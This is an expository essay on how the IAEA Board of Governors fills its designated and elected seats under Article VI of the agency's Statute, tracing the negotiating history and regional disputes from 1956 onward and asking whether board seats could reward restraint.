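# Reserved seats on the IAEA Board of Governors, and whether board seats can reward restraint

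## How states get onto the IAEA Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation established in Vienna in 1957, mainly promotes the peaceful use of nuclear science and checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In September 2026 it had 182 member states, which meet once a year in the General Conference and have one vote each. Between those meetings, the 35-member Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions. The General Conference elects 22 of the Board's members by region for two-year terms. The other 13 hold designated seats, which the outgoing Board fills each year with the states it considers most advanced in atomic technology, either in the world or in their own region.

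A government might deserve a seat on a governing board because it is strong in the technology, because its region has a right to be heard, or because it has held back from a dangerous capability within its reach. The IAEA's founders wrote the first two grounds into the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, but left out the third. Advocates of an international agency for artificial intelligence often take the IAEA as their model, and the founders of such an agency would also have to choose which grounds to include.

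### What the Board decides

Much of the Board's business concerns safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not used in weapons. A state accepts safeguards through an agreement with the agency, and the Board approves each agreement. According to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), a news report on Angola's election to the Board that September, the governors also approve the publication of the agency's safety standards. They submit the yearly budget to the General Conference, which can accept it or return it with recommendations. They appoint the Director General to a four-year term, subject to the Conference's approval, and the Director General works under the Board's authority.

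The Board's most serious power is over states that break their safeguards obligations. When inspectors report a breach, the Board decides whether to find the state in non-compliance. If it does, it calls on the state to fix the breach and reports the state to the United Nations Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's technical help. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 after the Board found it in non-compliance and suspended most technical cooperation with it.

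Every governor has one vote, whether their state was designated or elected. Most decisions require a simple majority of those present and voting, but the amount of the budget requires two thirds. With all 35 members voting, the 13 designated states are five votes short of a majority, though together they could block a budget. No single state has a veto. The advantage of a designated seat over an elected one is that the Board can renew it every year without limit.

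The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and binds every other party to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts that many of the states without nuclear weapons had insisted on this provision. The IAEA is older than the treaty, and a state can hold a seat on its Board without joining the NPT. India, which has never signed the treaty, took a designated seat on the first Board in 1957 and held one in 2025-26.

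### Article VI, step by step

Article VI of the IAEA's Statute sets out the steps for filling the Board. First, at least sixty days before the yearly General Conference, the outgoing Board picks the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Under the Statute, that technology includes producing source materials, chiefly uranium and thorium, so mining matters as well as engineering.

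The Board then goes through eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If none of the ten states is from a given area, the Board adds that area's most advanced member. The designated states serve from the close of the Conference until the end of the next one. Sitting designated members can vote on their own renewal because they belong to the outgoing Board.

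The General Conference fills the remaining 22 seats. Twenty of them are reserved for particular areas: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one each for South East Asia and the Pacific and for the Far East. Of the other two, one goes to a state from any of the three Asian and Pacific areas, and the other to a state from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. Terms overlap, so eleven seats come free each September. An elected member cannot be elected again for the following term. North America has no elected seats, and its two members, Canada and the United States, sit by designation.

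Much of the choosing happens before the Conference votes. According to Mayhew, the area groups settle among themselves whose turn it is for an elected seat. The groups also decide which states to admit, and the IAEA's secretariat has no say in this. A member state that no group has accepted, called "arealess" in the agency's jargon, therefore cannot be elected. Twelve states were still in that position in 2026.

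### The procedure applied to the Board of 2025-26

The Board announced its thirteen designations for 2025-26 in the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025), a one-page notice to the General Conference. In September the Conference elected eleven more members, whom the IAEA (2025) listed together with the full new Board. Another eleven, whose election the IAEA (2024) had announced a year earlier, were halfway through their terms. Sorted by area, the 35 look like this:

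| Area | Designated | Elected |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | none |
| Latin America | Brazil | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru, Venezuela |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Georgia, Lithuania, Romania |
| Africa | South Africa | Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Niger, Togo |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia |
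| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Thailand |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines |

The elected column matches the quotas, with one floating seat held by an African state and the other by a state in the Middle East and South Asia. The designated column is a little harder to check, because the Board does not reveal which states it counts among the worldwide ten and which it has added to represent their area. Mayhew found that the Board made this distinction openly only at the first General Conference.

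Most of the ten can still be worked out by counting the designated states in each area. An area receives an extra member only if it has nobody among the ten, so any area with two or more designated states must have all of them in the ten. That accounts for eight places, with two from North America, four from Western Europe and two from the Far East. The remaining two belong to two of the five states that are their area's only designated member: Australia, Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa.

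The ten almost certainly include Russia, which has one of the largest nuclear industries in the world, and India, which runs some two dozen power reactors. The three extra members, which bring the total to thirteen, come from Latin America (Brazil), Africa (South Africa) and South East Asia and the Pacific (Australia). Brazil and South Africa have two power reactors each, and Australia has none, though it is a large uranium producer.

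The numbers 13 and 35 depend on where the ten come from and do not appear in Article VI. If the Board ranked Brazil among the ten in place of the Netherlands, Latin America would no longer qualify for an extra member, and the Board would shrink to 34.

In June 2026 the governors repeated the process for 2026-27, and in September the General Conference filled the eleven vacant elected seats. Angola won one of them. allAfrica, citing Angola's embassy in Austria, counted it among six seats reserved for Africa, but the Statute guarantees the continent only five, four elected and one designated. The sixth must be the floating seat, for which two other areas also compete.

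### Seats that states hold in turn

Eleven of the thirteen designated states have been the same in every recent year: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other two seats are the Latin American one, in which Argentina and Brazil alternate, and a fourth West European one, which a group of smaller states share beside France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Statute doesn't provide for either arrangement, but both are clear from the membership lists.

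| Board year | Designated for Latin America | Elected at the same time | Fourth West European state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 | Argentina | Brazil | Belgium |
| 2022-23 | Argentina | Brazil | Switzerland |
| 2023-24 | Argentina | Brazil | Finland |
| 2024-25 | Brazil | Argentina | Belgium |
| 2025-26 | Brazil | Argentina | Netherlands |

The designations for 2019-20 come from the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (2019). The full Board for that year, printed in Nuclear Engineering International (2019), also includes Brazil, so Brazil must have held an elected seat. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (2022) and *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024) supply two more rows. For 2023-24, removing the states elected that year and those whose election the IAEA (2022) had reported from the Board that the IAEA (2023) announced leaves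 the designated members, including Argentina and Finland.

Argentina and Brazil have exchanged the designated seat since the Board's early years. Mayhew's tables of the early Boards show Brazil in the designated seat and Argentina in an elected one in 1957, the reverse by 1963, and the original arrangement again by 1973. The IAEA's *Elections of Members to the Board of Governors* (1975) lists Argentina as the designated state, and the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1993) lists Brazil.

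In recent years the two countries have swapped seats every two years, matching the term of an elected seat. While one holds the designated seat, the other holds an elected one, so neither has to leave the Board. The ban on immediate re-election does not prevent this because it only covers a return to the same category. If the pattern continues, Argentina will hold the designated seat in 2026-27.

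The two neighbours take turns, though the lead in nuclear technology does not change hands every second year. A charitable reading is that they alternate because they are roughly level, since both run power reactors and both can enrich uranium. On that reading, the Board still respects the spirit of Article VI, but it is accepting an understanding between two governments instead of judging which of them is ahead, as the text requires.

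The West European arrangement looks newer. Italy had the fourth place on the lists for 1973, 1975 and 1993, and the seat began to rotate some time after that. The states that share it have also found a way to stay on the Board for three years in a row, instead of an ordinary elected member's two, by holding an elected seat just before or after the designated one. Finland moved from an elected seat to the designated one in 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in 2025. Belgium went the other way, from the designated seat in 2024-25 to an elected seat that runs until 2027.

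### The size of the Board since 1957

The first Board had a second category of designated seats, which came out of the negotiations of 1955-56. Two went to producers of source materials and one to a supplier of technical assistance. Three amendments to Article VI have since entered into force.

| From | Designated | Elected | Total | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | First Board: five most advanced states, five more for their areas, three producers and suppliers |
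| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | Two more elected seats |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | Nine most advanced states in place of five; end of the class for producers and suppliers; ten more elected seats |
| 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | China joins; ten most advanced states in place of nine |

Board practice can change before the Statute does, as it did with China. China joined the agency in 1984 and, as Mayhew notes, has held a designated seat ever since, although the amendment that made room for it took effect only in 1990. A further amendment, adopted by the General Conference in 1999, would enlarge the Board to 43 but still lacks the acceptances it needs.

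Designated states had more than half the seats in 1957 and have had a little over a third since 1973. Their number has barely changed, and almost all the seats added since 1957 have been elected ones. Eight states were designated members in 1957, 1963, 1973, 1975, 1993 and 2025: Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, and the Soviet Union, later succeeded by Russia. South Africa was also a designated member until 1977, when the Board replaced it with Egypt.

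### What the rule leaves open

Article VI's rule depends on the words "most advanced", but the Statute does not define them. A government could cite its reactors, research, fuel plants or uranium mines, and the text does not specify how much each should count. It also does not require the Board to publish a ranking or give reasons. An expert group that the governors set up in 1995 won fair support for a list of criteria, according to Mayhew, but its members could not agree on how to weigh them.

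Germany, for example, shut its last power reactors in April 2023, and the Board continued to designate it. That may be sound, since Germany still enriches uranium and operates research reactors, or it may be habit, and the Statute provides no way to tell which.

Article VI also has no test of conduct for a designated seat, and no other clause of the Statute ties designation to how a state behaves between admission and suspension. Before admitting a new member, the Board and the General Conference must consider whether the state is able and willing to act in accordance with the United Nations Charter. Under Article XIX, the Conference can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds majority for persistent violations of the Statute or of agreements made under it.

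The European Union encountered this gap in June 2026, when the governors designated the members for 2026-27. *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI, and called it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate the sovereignty and territorial integrity of another IAEA member. The EU argued that membership carries obligations as well as privileges, and that designated members have even more reason than others to respect the Charter. Yet it only took note of the decision, and pointed to no provision under which the Board could have left Russia out.

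As long as "most advanced" has no fixed meaning, a majority of governors can let a state's behaviour influence their votes and still present the result as a judgement about technology. However, behaving well does not give a state a claim to a seat.

Whether a seat could still work as a reward depends partly on status, meaning a state's recognised rank among other states. Status is distinct from power and wealth, so a poorer country can have more of it than a richer one. A designated seat may bring status because a body of governments has publicly placed its holder among the leading nuclear states.

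Restraint is a state's choice not to build or use a dangerous capability that it could acquire. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations and stops there has exercised restraint, but a country with no reactors, no enrichment plant and few nuclear engineers has not done so just by having no bomb. Because restraint requires a good deal of capability, the two are hard to separate in the Board's membership. Japan and France, for example, hold the same kind of seat under Article VI. Japan could claim its seat on either ground, since it has an advanced nuclear industry and no nuclear weapons. France has both the industry and the weapons, so it could claim a seat only as an advanced state.

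## Seats for the most capable states

The IAEA's designated seats follow a capability rule, which gives seats on an agency's board to the states strongest in the technology the agency governs. Such a rule made sense to governments that expected to provide most of what the IAEA would handle. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the leading nuclear countries give uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store the material and distribute it for peaceful use. Fissionable material meant mainly enriched uranium and plutonium, and very few states could make either in the mid-1950s.

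Bechhoefer and Stein, who advised the American negotiators, explained in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that the drafters gave the Board more power than the General Conference because the few states with fissionable material or large uranium resources would make the great bulk of contributions. Mayhew recounts that Belgium, which mined uranium in its colony, the Congo, told the other drafters in March 1956 that there would be no agency without the producers of source materials, and claimed representation for them "as a right accruing to them as producers".

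Another argument was competence. Morehead Patterson, the American representative in the first round of talks, argued that a meeting of every member state could not handle the agency's daily technical work. A British delegate later added that the General Conference was inherently unfit to be an executive, and that some decisions could not wait a year for its next meeting. These are good reasons for a small board that meets often, but they would apply equally if the members elected every seat. Bechhoefer and Stein noted that the World Health Organization already had a wholly elected executive body.

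Designation adds continuity. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who had developed one of the first industrial processes for extracting plutonium, was France's governor for 23 years, according to the IAEA's 1997 memoir collection, *International Atomic Energy Agency*. A country that depends on elections cannot keep an expert on the Board for that long.

The advanced states could also do without the agency. In October 1956 the United States promised it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, while the Soviet Union had offered 50 kilograms of fissionable material and the United Kingdom 20, so the agency would have had almost nothing to distribute without the Americans. All three powers could give the same help through bilateral agreements, and Bechhoefer and Stein warned that this might leave the agency with hardly any projects. Governments that didn't need the agency were unlikely to accept decisions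 by a Board on which they had no seat.

### From contributors to the "most advanced"

The first American outline of the agency, which the State Department gave to the Soviet ambassador in March 1954, put the principal contributors on the Board. It also suggested giving them special voting privileges on matters such as allocating fissionable material.

Eight states produced the first full draft in August 1955: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The last five joined the talks as uranium producers (Fischer, *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1997).

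Their draft proposed a Board of 16 with three classes of seat. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and fissionable material, and five to the principal producers and contributors of source materials. The General Conference would elect the other six members. Some countries kept their uranium output secret, so the drafters could not rank the producers. Instead, they named eight states to share the five producer seats. Israel, one of about forty governments that sent comments, replied that no major international organisation chose its governing body by such a tortuous method.

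The drafters had considered simpler methods. One was to weight each state's vote by its contributions, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund do, but they could not find a way to compare contributions of different materials. They also rejected permanent seats for the leading atomic powers, because they could not devise criteria that would last. The Soviet Union at first insisted that no state should have a privileged position in the agency, but three months later, in October 1955, it proposed that the permanent members of the UN Security Council should also be permanent members of the Board. This would have based the seats on political rank instead of nuclear technology.

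The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India then joined the drafting group, and the twelve states met in Washington from February to April 1956. Goldschmidt, who was there for France, recalled in the IAEA memoirs that the Board was the most difficult question. He partly blamed the "intransigence" of the uranium and thorium producers, whose entire output went to Western weapons programmes.

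India warned the group that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" in the past. It also supplied the solution, a formula it had discussed beforehand with South Africa. The formula divided the world into eight regions and guaranteed a seat to the most advanced state in each.

On 18 April the group adopted the *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956). The Board would now have 23 members. Five seats were for the states most advanced in atomic technology worldwide, and five more were for the most advanced states in regions the first five left out. The other three designated seats were for two producers of source materials and one supplier of technical assistance. The General Conference would elect ten members instead of six, but the designated states would still have a majority.

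The twelve states also changed the condition for a designated seat. The 1955 draft had required actual contributions, but under the new text a state only had to be advanced. States choose whether to contribute, so the earlier draft contained a mild conduct rule, meaning one that gives or withdraws seats according to how a state behaves.

Denmark and Iran tried to restore the link at the conference that completed the Statute in New York that autumn, proposing that the Board take contributions into account when it designated the most advanced states. The Danish delegate argued that nobody there would want an advanced country to hold a seat if it was unwilling to contribute. South Africa replied that it would be hard to decide which transactions counted as contributions and what each was worth, much the same difficulty that had led to the rejection of weighted voting. Denmark and Iran withdrew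 their amendment. Bechhoefer and Stein concluded that the five leading powers could therefore keep their places "regardless of whether they actually contribute to the Agency".

### The first Board

The negotiators had largely decided among themselves who would hold the designated seats. According to the IAEA's *The Board of Governors, 1957-1973*, the first Board met in Vienna on 4 October 1957 with the following members.

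| Class of seat | Members in 1957 |
|---|---|
| Five most advanced states | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in the remaining areas | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Producers of source materials | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| Supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |
| Elected | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Korea, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, Turkey |

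Of the ten states in the first two rows, all but Japan had been in the drafting group. The three drafters not among the ten each got a producer's seat every second year. Belgium alternated with Portugal, and Czechoslovakia with Poland. Fischer writes that there was also a tacit understanding that the supplier's seat would rotate among Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

Every government that helped write the rule thus obtained a seat under it, which is a reason to be cautious about the drafters' assurance that nobody could devise a better formula. This does not make the choices wrong, since the United States and the Soviet Union would have come first on almost any measure.

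They gave that assurance repeatedly in New York. The American delegate called the arrangement "a finely balanced compromise" and said that changing even a small part would affect the whole. The Philippines had proposed filling the three producers' and suppliers' seats by election, but did not press for a vote. An amendment to guarantee two elected seats to Africa and the Middle East failed on a tie, 26 to 26. The conference then approved Article VI by 71 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

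The critics won two concessions. The General Conference would consider a general review of the Statute at its fifth annual session, and states from Africa, Asia and Latin America received all six elected places on the Preparatory Commission, the temporary body that would designate members of the first Board. The twelve drafting states held the other twelve places, so two thirds of the members judging which states were the most advanced had also drafted the criterion.

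### Monopoly, unequal status and proof

Burma, Denmark and Egypt, which took no part in the Washington talks, all objected to the plans. Burma feared that the producers' seats could lead to a "monopoly" by some countries. The drafters partly met this objection by cutting the number of these seats from five to two and barring a producer from holding one in consecutive years. They put no such limit on the ten seats for the most advanced states.

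The producers' seats soon looked out of date. The Congo became independent in 1960, but the Statute still listed Belgium among the producers until 1973, when an amendment abolished both the producers' seats and the supplier's seat. Uranium still counts towards being "most advanced", but a state can now get a seat for its mines alone only if the Board decides that they make it the most advanced country in its region.

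Denmark complained that the plan would create "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Supporters of a capability rule cannot fully answer this complaint, because the rule ranks states. They can say that the ranking is open to change, unlike the permanent seats on the Security Council, which the UN Charter assigns to five named powers. West Germany and Italy rose into the designated group in 1973, when the number of worldwide places went from five to nine. States have left the group less often, and all five of the original leaders were still designated members in 2025-26.

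Egypt made the most practical demand, that countries claiming a seat for their superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. The drafters never gave a proper answer, and secrecy would have made one difficult, because the uranium producers would not all publish their output and much of the most advanced work was military. The negotiators relied instead on private understandings about which countries belonged in which seats.

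### Later defences of the rule

The original argument based on supply soon weakened. Fischer writes that the IAEA never became a bank for nuclear material and did little even as a broker. Many members of the US Congress preferred to supply other countries directly, so that they could decide who received American material. The advanced states had secured their seats and then bypassed the agency when supplying material, though they made more use of its inspectors. In the 1960s most IAEA safeguards began with a request from the two parties to a supply agreement.

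When a committee of the Board reviewed Article VI in 1969, the defenders of designated seats talked more about participation than about material. India welcomed Italy's account of the philosophy behind the Statute, which held that the Board had to combine geographical representation with the need for the most advanced states to "participate directly and continuously in the work of the Agency". India had warned of a new colonialism in 1956, but by 1969 it had held a designated seat for twelve years.

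The United States said more frankly that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". But only ten states at a time could hold the designated seats that the Board could renew every year. The eleventh member may have been Italy, or whichever of Argentina and Brazil then held an elected seat, since all three had been on the Board in both 1957 and 1963.

Belgium offered a different defence in 1985, when Spain proposed a Board of 44. It supported the plan partly because the plan would preserve the "blocking third", the votes needed to block decisions that require a two-thirds majority, such as the amount of the budget. Belgium argued that no reform had any chance without this, "however regrettable that might seem".

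Belgium seems to have had in mind a third made up of Western Europe, Canada, the United States, Japan and Australia. With all 35 governors voting, a budget needed 24 votes, so 12 states could block it. Western Europe had eight seats, and the other four countries brought the total to exactly 12. On Spain's proposed Board of 44, blocking a budget would have taken 15 votes. Western Europe would have had 11 seats, so the same group would again have had exactly enough.

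Belgium's point is about what the advanced states would accept, not about technical skill. It is probably correct, since an amendment to the Statute needs approval from two thirds of the members. But it is a better explanation of why such seats survive than of why any state deserves one.

### Pakistan's proposal and China's seat

In the 1969 review, Pakistan proposed a much narrower test. According to Mayhew, it argued that if the Board had to keep permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. The NPT, which distinguished those states from all others, had opened for signature the year before. Pakistan's test would have limited permanent seats to the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and France, because the People's Republic of China was not yet in the agency. Canada, Japan and Pakistan's rival India would have lost theirs.

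The proposal found little support. The United Arab Republic (now Egypt) suggested reserving seats for the same four powers and dividing the rest by region, but that plan also failed. By June 1970 Pakistan itself had gone back to a text that reserved seats for the "most advanced" states.

The governors may have rejected Pakistan's criterion because they refused to treat the bomb as a mark of rank. They also had a simpler motive, since most of the states with designated seats had no nuclear weapons and would have lost those seats. Pakistan may not have expected its proposal to pass. The wording was conditional, and Pakistan could have been trying to show how hard permanent seats were to justify on any ground.

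The Board moved to add a seat for China in 1984, when the People's Republic joined the IAEA. It agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend an amendment raising the number of worldwide places from nine to ten, and the General Conference adopted it that year. By then, members had argued about the elected seats for seven years without result. Pakistan warned that if the Board refused a modest increase for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, it would face demands for a much bigger one. Canada questioned whether members should reopen the matter so soon after agreeing to a new designated seat.

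China's amendment was easy partly because it added a tenth worldwide place, which let all the existing holders stay. With only nine, China's arrival could have pushed one of them out. The silence in the Board also suggests that no governor doubted that China belonged among the most advanced states.

Yet China had no nuclear power station in operation in 1984, and its first did not begin to supply electricity until December 1991. By 1984 it could enrich uranium, produce plutonium and build nuclear bombs, the first of which it had tested in 1964. It was also a permanent member of the Security Council, though the record does not show how much that influenced the governors. Much of China's technological claim to a seat must have come from its weapons programme.

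The rule is therefore less neutral about nuclear weapons than the rejection of Pakistan's proposal implies. A country can be designated without having a bomb, as Canada and Japan had been since 1957. But "most advanced" covers skills and plants of military origin as well as civilian ones, so building weapons can strengthen a state's claim to a seat, while a state that could have built them and chose not to can cite only its civilian work.

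## Seats by region and equal right

Most IAEA members will never be among the states most advanced in atomic technology, so their claim to a Board seat has to rest on membership itself. They find support in Article IV.C of the Statute, which commits the agency to the sovereign equality of all its members, meaning that they have the same legal standing whatever their size, wealth or power. Many governments have concluded that every member should have a fair chance of a seat, usually by dividing the seats by region.

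This argument is strong largely because the Board judges whether states have complied with safeguards. A government that must answer to the Board has a stake in its decisions even if the country has no reactors. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fifth Meeting* (1978), Pakistan's delegate argued in 1977 that a Board with growing safeguards responsibilities should represent opinion in every part of the world.

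Reserved seats also tend to give states with an early technical lead a lasting advantage. A state that gets onto the Board through its lead can vote every year to renew its own seat and can help decide any proposal to change the rule. India was referring to this kind of dominance when it warned in 1956 of a new "colonial situation". Since 2015, as Mayhew recounts, Iran has complained of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states, which in its view leaves the more representative General Conference subordinate to the Board. The United Kingdom answered that the Board was "the Agency's highest policy-making body", which does not explain why the same states should always sit on it. Iran is not a neutral critic, since the Board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2005, but its description fits eleven of the thirteen designated seats.

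Iran exaggerated when it suggested that most members could never sit on the Board. Of the agency's 182 members, 13 are designated states and 12 belong to no area. The other 157 share the eleven elected seats that come free each year. If they took strict turns, each would serve a two-year term about once every fourteen years.

The IAEA's founders wrote both sovereign equality and designated seats into the Statute, so they can't have thought that one ruled out the other. The principle of equality is more useful against two narrower wrongs: states in some regions have a worse chance of an elected seat, and states outside every region have no chance at all. Most of the disputes since 1957 have been about one or the other.

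### Africa's missing seat

The first Statute put Africa and the Middle East in a single area, whose designated seat went to South Africa, then under apartheid. Ghana's delegate later explained the grouping by saying that Africa had been "all but non-existent" for the rest of the world until about 1957.

At the 1956 conference, Liberia proposed splitting the area in two so that each part would have an elected seat, but it lost the vote. The amendment to guarantee the combined area two elected seats had a similar aim and failed on a tie. Mexico had warned that if the amendment passed, Latin America would ask for a guarantee too.

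African governments had to rely instead on an unwritten understanding, which South Africa described to the Board in February 1961. Seven of the ten elected seats belonged to particular areas and three were "floating" seats. Latin America was to have two of the floating seats, and Africa and the Middle East the third, but not every government had committed itself to this. At the first election, in 1957, Guatemala and Peru took two floating seats for Latin America, but Turkey took the third instead of Morocco, the candidate of Africa and the Middle East. South Africa said the result had created "a psychological situation of mistrust".

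Other private bargains from the same negotiations held up much better. Belgium and Portugal, for example, alternated in their producer's seat as agreed. These bargains probably held because the Board itself filled the designated seats, and the states that had made the bargains dominated the Board. Africa's seat, by contrast, depended on a vote of the whole General Conference.

In 1960 the Conference asked the Board for an amendment that would improve the position of Africa and the Middle East. South Africa proposed two more elected seats. Argentina, afraid that Latin America would lose a floating seat, preferred two more designated ones. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the whole Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. Iraq and Mexico then proposed an amendment that added two elected seats and guaranteed three to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East.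 Every governor except Argentina's supported it, though Canada's did so "without enthusiasm".

The General Conference approved the amendment by acclamation in October 1961. At the same session it again elected no state from Africa and the Middle East, although there was an African candidate. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly".

As a stopgap, the United Kingdom suggested that two states from the area join in the Board's work until the next Conference, with every right of a governor except the vote. Some governors objected to "second-class membership", but none voted against the plan, and the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia. They took up their places after the 1962 Conference, which had again failed to elect an African state. The amendment entered into force in February 1963. Its written quota succeeded where the understanding had failed, and that September's Board included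 Congo, Morocco and Iran in the three seats for Africa and the Middle East.

### The vote of 1970

The next change began in 1968, when a United Nations conference of states without nuclear weapons recommended a Board that reflected "equitable geographical distribution" and a broad range of views from developing countries. The General Conference asked the Board to review Article VI, and by February 1970 a committee of governors had eight competing proposals. In July the Board gave up on a common text and sent five versions to the Conference without recommending any.

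Two of these drew most of the attention. The first, which grew out of an Italian proposal, raised the number of worldwide "most advanced" places from five to nine and the number of elected seats to 22. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred a Board of 31, arguing that developing countries would have proportionately more weight on a smaller body. They also objected that the Italian plan would give Western Europe two more permanent seats. At the Conference, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried to cut the nine places to seven, but delegates adopted the plan with all nine by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions.

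Under the new rule, which took effect in 1973, Africa became a separate area with four elected seats, and the Middle East joined South Asia. But the extra seats were not distributed in proportion to the growth in membership. Nigeria later calculated that since 1963 Western Europe had gained three members and two seats, and Latin America two members and two seats. Africa, the Middle East and South Asia together had gained 16 members and three seats. Mayhew's lists of the 1963 and 1973 Boards confirm the seat numbers.

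### The proposal of 1977

Four years after the new rule took effect, Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia, which would have enlarged the Board from 34 members to 39. The table below uses figures from the memorandum in which they argued their case, printed in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1977), and adds the effect of the proposal. Some figures are fractions because the sponsors divided each floating seat equally among the areas that could compete for it.

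| Area | Members | Board seats | Share of members on the Board | Share under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Latin America | 19 | 6 | 32% | 32% |
| Western Europe | 23 | 8 | 35% | 35% |
| Eastern Europe | 11 | 4 | 36% | 36% |
| Africa | 25 | 5⅓ | 21% | 33% |
| Middle East and South Asia | 16 | 3⅔ | 23% | 35% |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 2⅔ | 38% | 38% |
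| Far East | 6 | 2⅓ | 39% | 39% |

Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23%, but less than 16% of the Board's seats. Pakistan showed that elected seats, as well as designated ones, contributed to the gap. Leaving the designated seats aside, 39 states in the two areas shared seven elected seats, while 58 states elsewhere shared fifteen. With two-year terms, a state in the first group would spend about nine years off the Board between terms, and a state in the second group less than six.

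The sponsors wanted to add seats because they saw no chance of moving existing ones between regions. Nigeria's governor said no region would ever be persuaded to give one up. This reluctance has shaped every reform of the Board since. Correcting an imbalance means enlarging the Board, so a government that dislikes the correction can object to the larger size. Mexico, unusually, backed the proposal even though it would have reduced Latin America's share of the Board from about 17% to 15%.

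The sponsors also wanted to end the ban on immediate re-election. Mexico pointed out that elected members had to step down while the Board could redesignate the others without limit. The United States defended the ban as a way to let more states take part. The United Kingdom thought it contradictory to make it easier for the same countries to stay when so many wanted to serve. That was a fair criticism, and the sponsors said they were willing to consider re-election separately.

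### The American and British replies

The United Kingdom's main objection to the extra seats was that a deliberative body became less efficient beyond a certain size, which its governor did not specify. He also said that other United Nations bodies had always grown by more than originally proposed. Nigeria had pointed out the day before that three other UN agencies had governing bodies larger than the proposed 39, with 56 members at the International Labour Organisation, 48 at UNESCO and 42 at the Food and Agriculture Organization.

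Nigeria also cited the Director General's remark that the UN system regarded the Board as effective. The remark was about a Board of 34, so it was not evidence that a Board of 39 would work. But that Board was already nine seats larger than the one before 1973, and the critics offered no evidence that the growth had done harm. The United States gave more detailed reasons against enlargement in 1987, when members were discussing a Board of 44. It expected consultations to be harder for the chair, consensus to be slower, political blocs to bargain more and costs to rise. These concerns are all plausible, but the Board had accepted a 35th seat for China without discussion in 1984.

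The American delegate argued in 1977 that fair representation also had to take account of how advanced a region was in nuclear technology. Bangladesh retorted that the United States had found "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". Niger thought it absurd that regions containing the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard.

The technology argument fits the text of Article VI badly. The Statute already used technical advancement to fill twelve seats. For the elected seats, it required "equitable representation on the Board as a whole of the members in the areas". Applying the technical test to those seats too would count the same advantage twice. Western Europe already had four designated seats and four elected ones, while Africa, with two more member states, had one designated seat and a little over four elected ones. The American delegate had a stronger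 argument when he said that some states with important nuclear programmes had less chance of a seat than states with hardly any. But that is a reason to reconsider who gets the designated seats, as Spain proposed a few years later.

He also argued that 14 governors from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe represented states that together paid more than 80% of the agency's assessed contributions, while Africa, the Middle East and South Asia already held nine of the 34 seats. However, the Statute does not tie seats to payments, and because assessed contributions broadly follow a country's capacity to pay, a rule based on them would mostly reward wealth. By 1983 the United States was no longer making this argument.

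Contributors have a stronger claim to a say over the budget. In 1985 Belgium defended the Western states' "blocking third". These states had exactly the twelve votes they needed to block a decision on a Board of 34, but they would have needed fourteen on a Board of 39. Keeping this power may have mattered to them at least as much as efficiency.

The sponsors could not pass the amendment alone, because it needed a two-thirds majority and their two areas had 41 of the agency's 110 members. They decided not to insist on a vote and accepted a milder resolution from Yugoslavia, whose wording took another meeting to settle. The IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Meeting* (1978) shows delegates arguing over a reference to the "under-representation" of the two areas. The United States suggested that the text refer to a proposal "claiming" under-representation. Sudan objected that this cast doubt on a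 plain fact. The committee settled on "representation", and the Conference asked the Board only to give the matter "further consideration".

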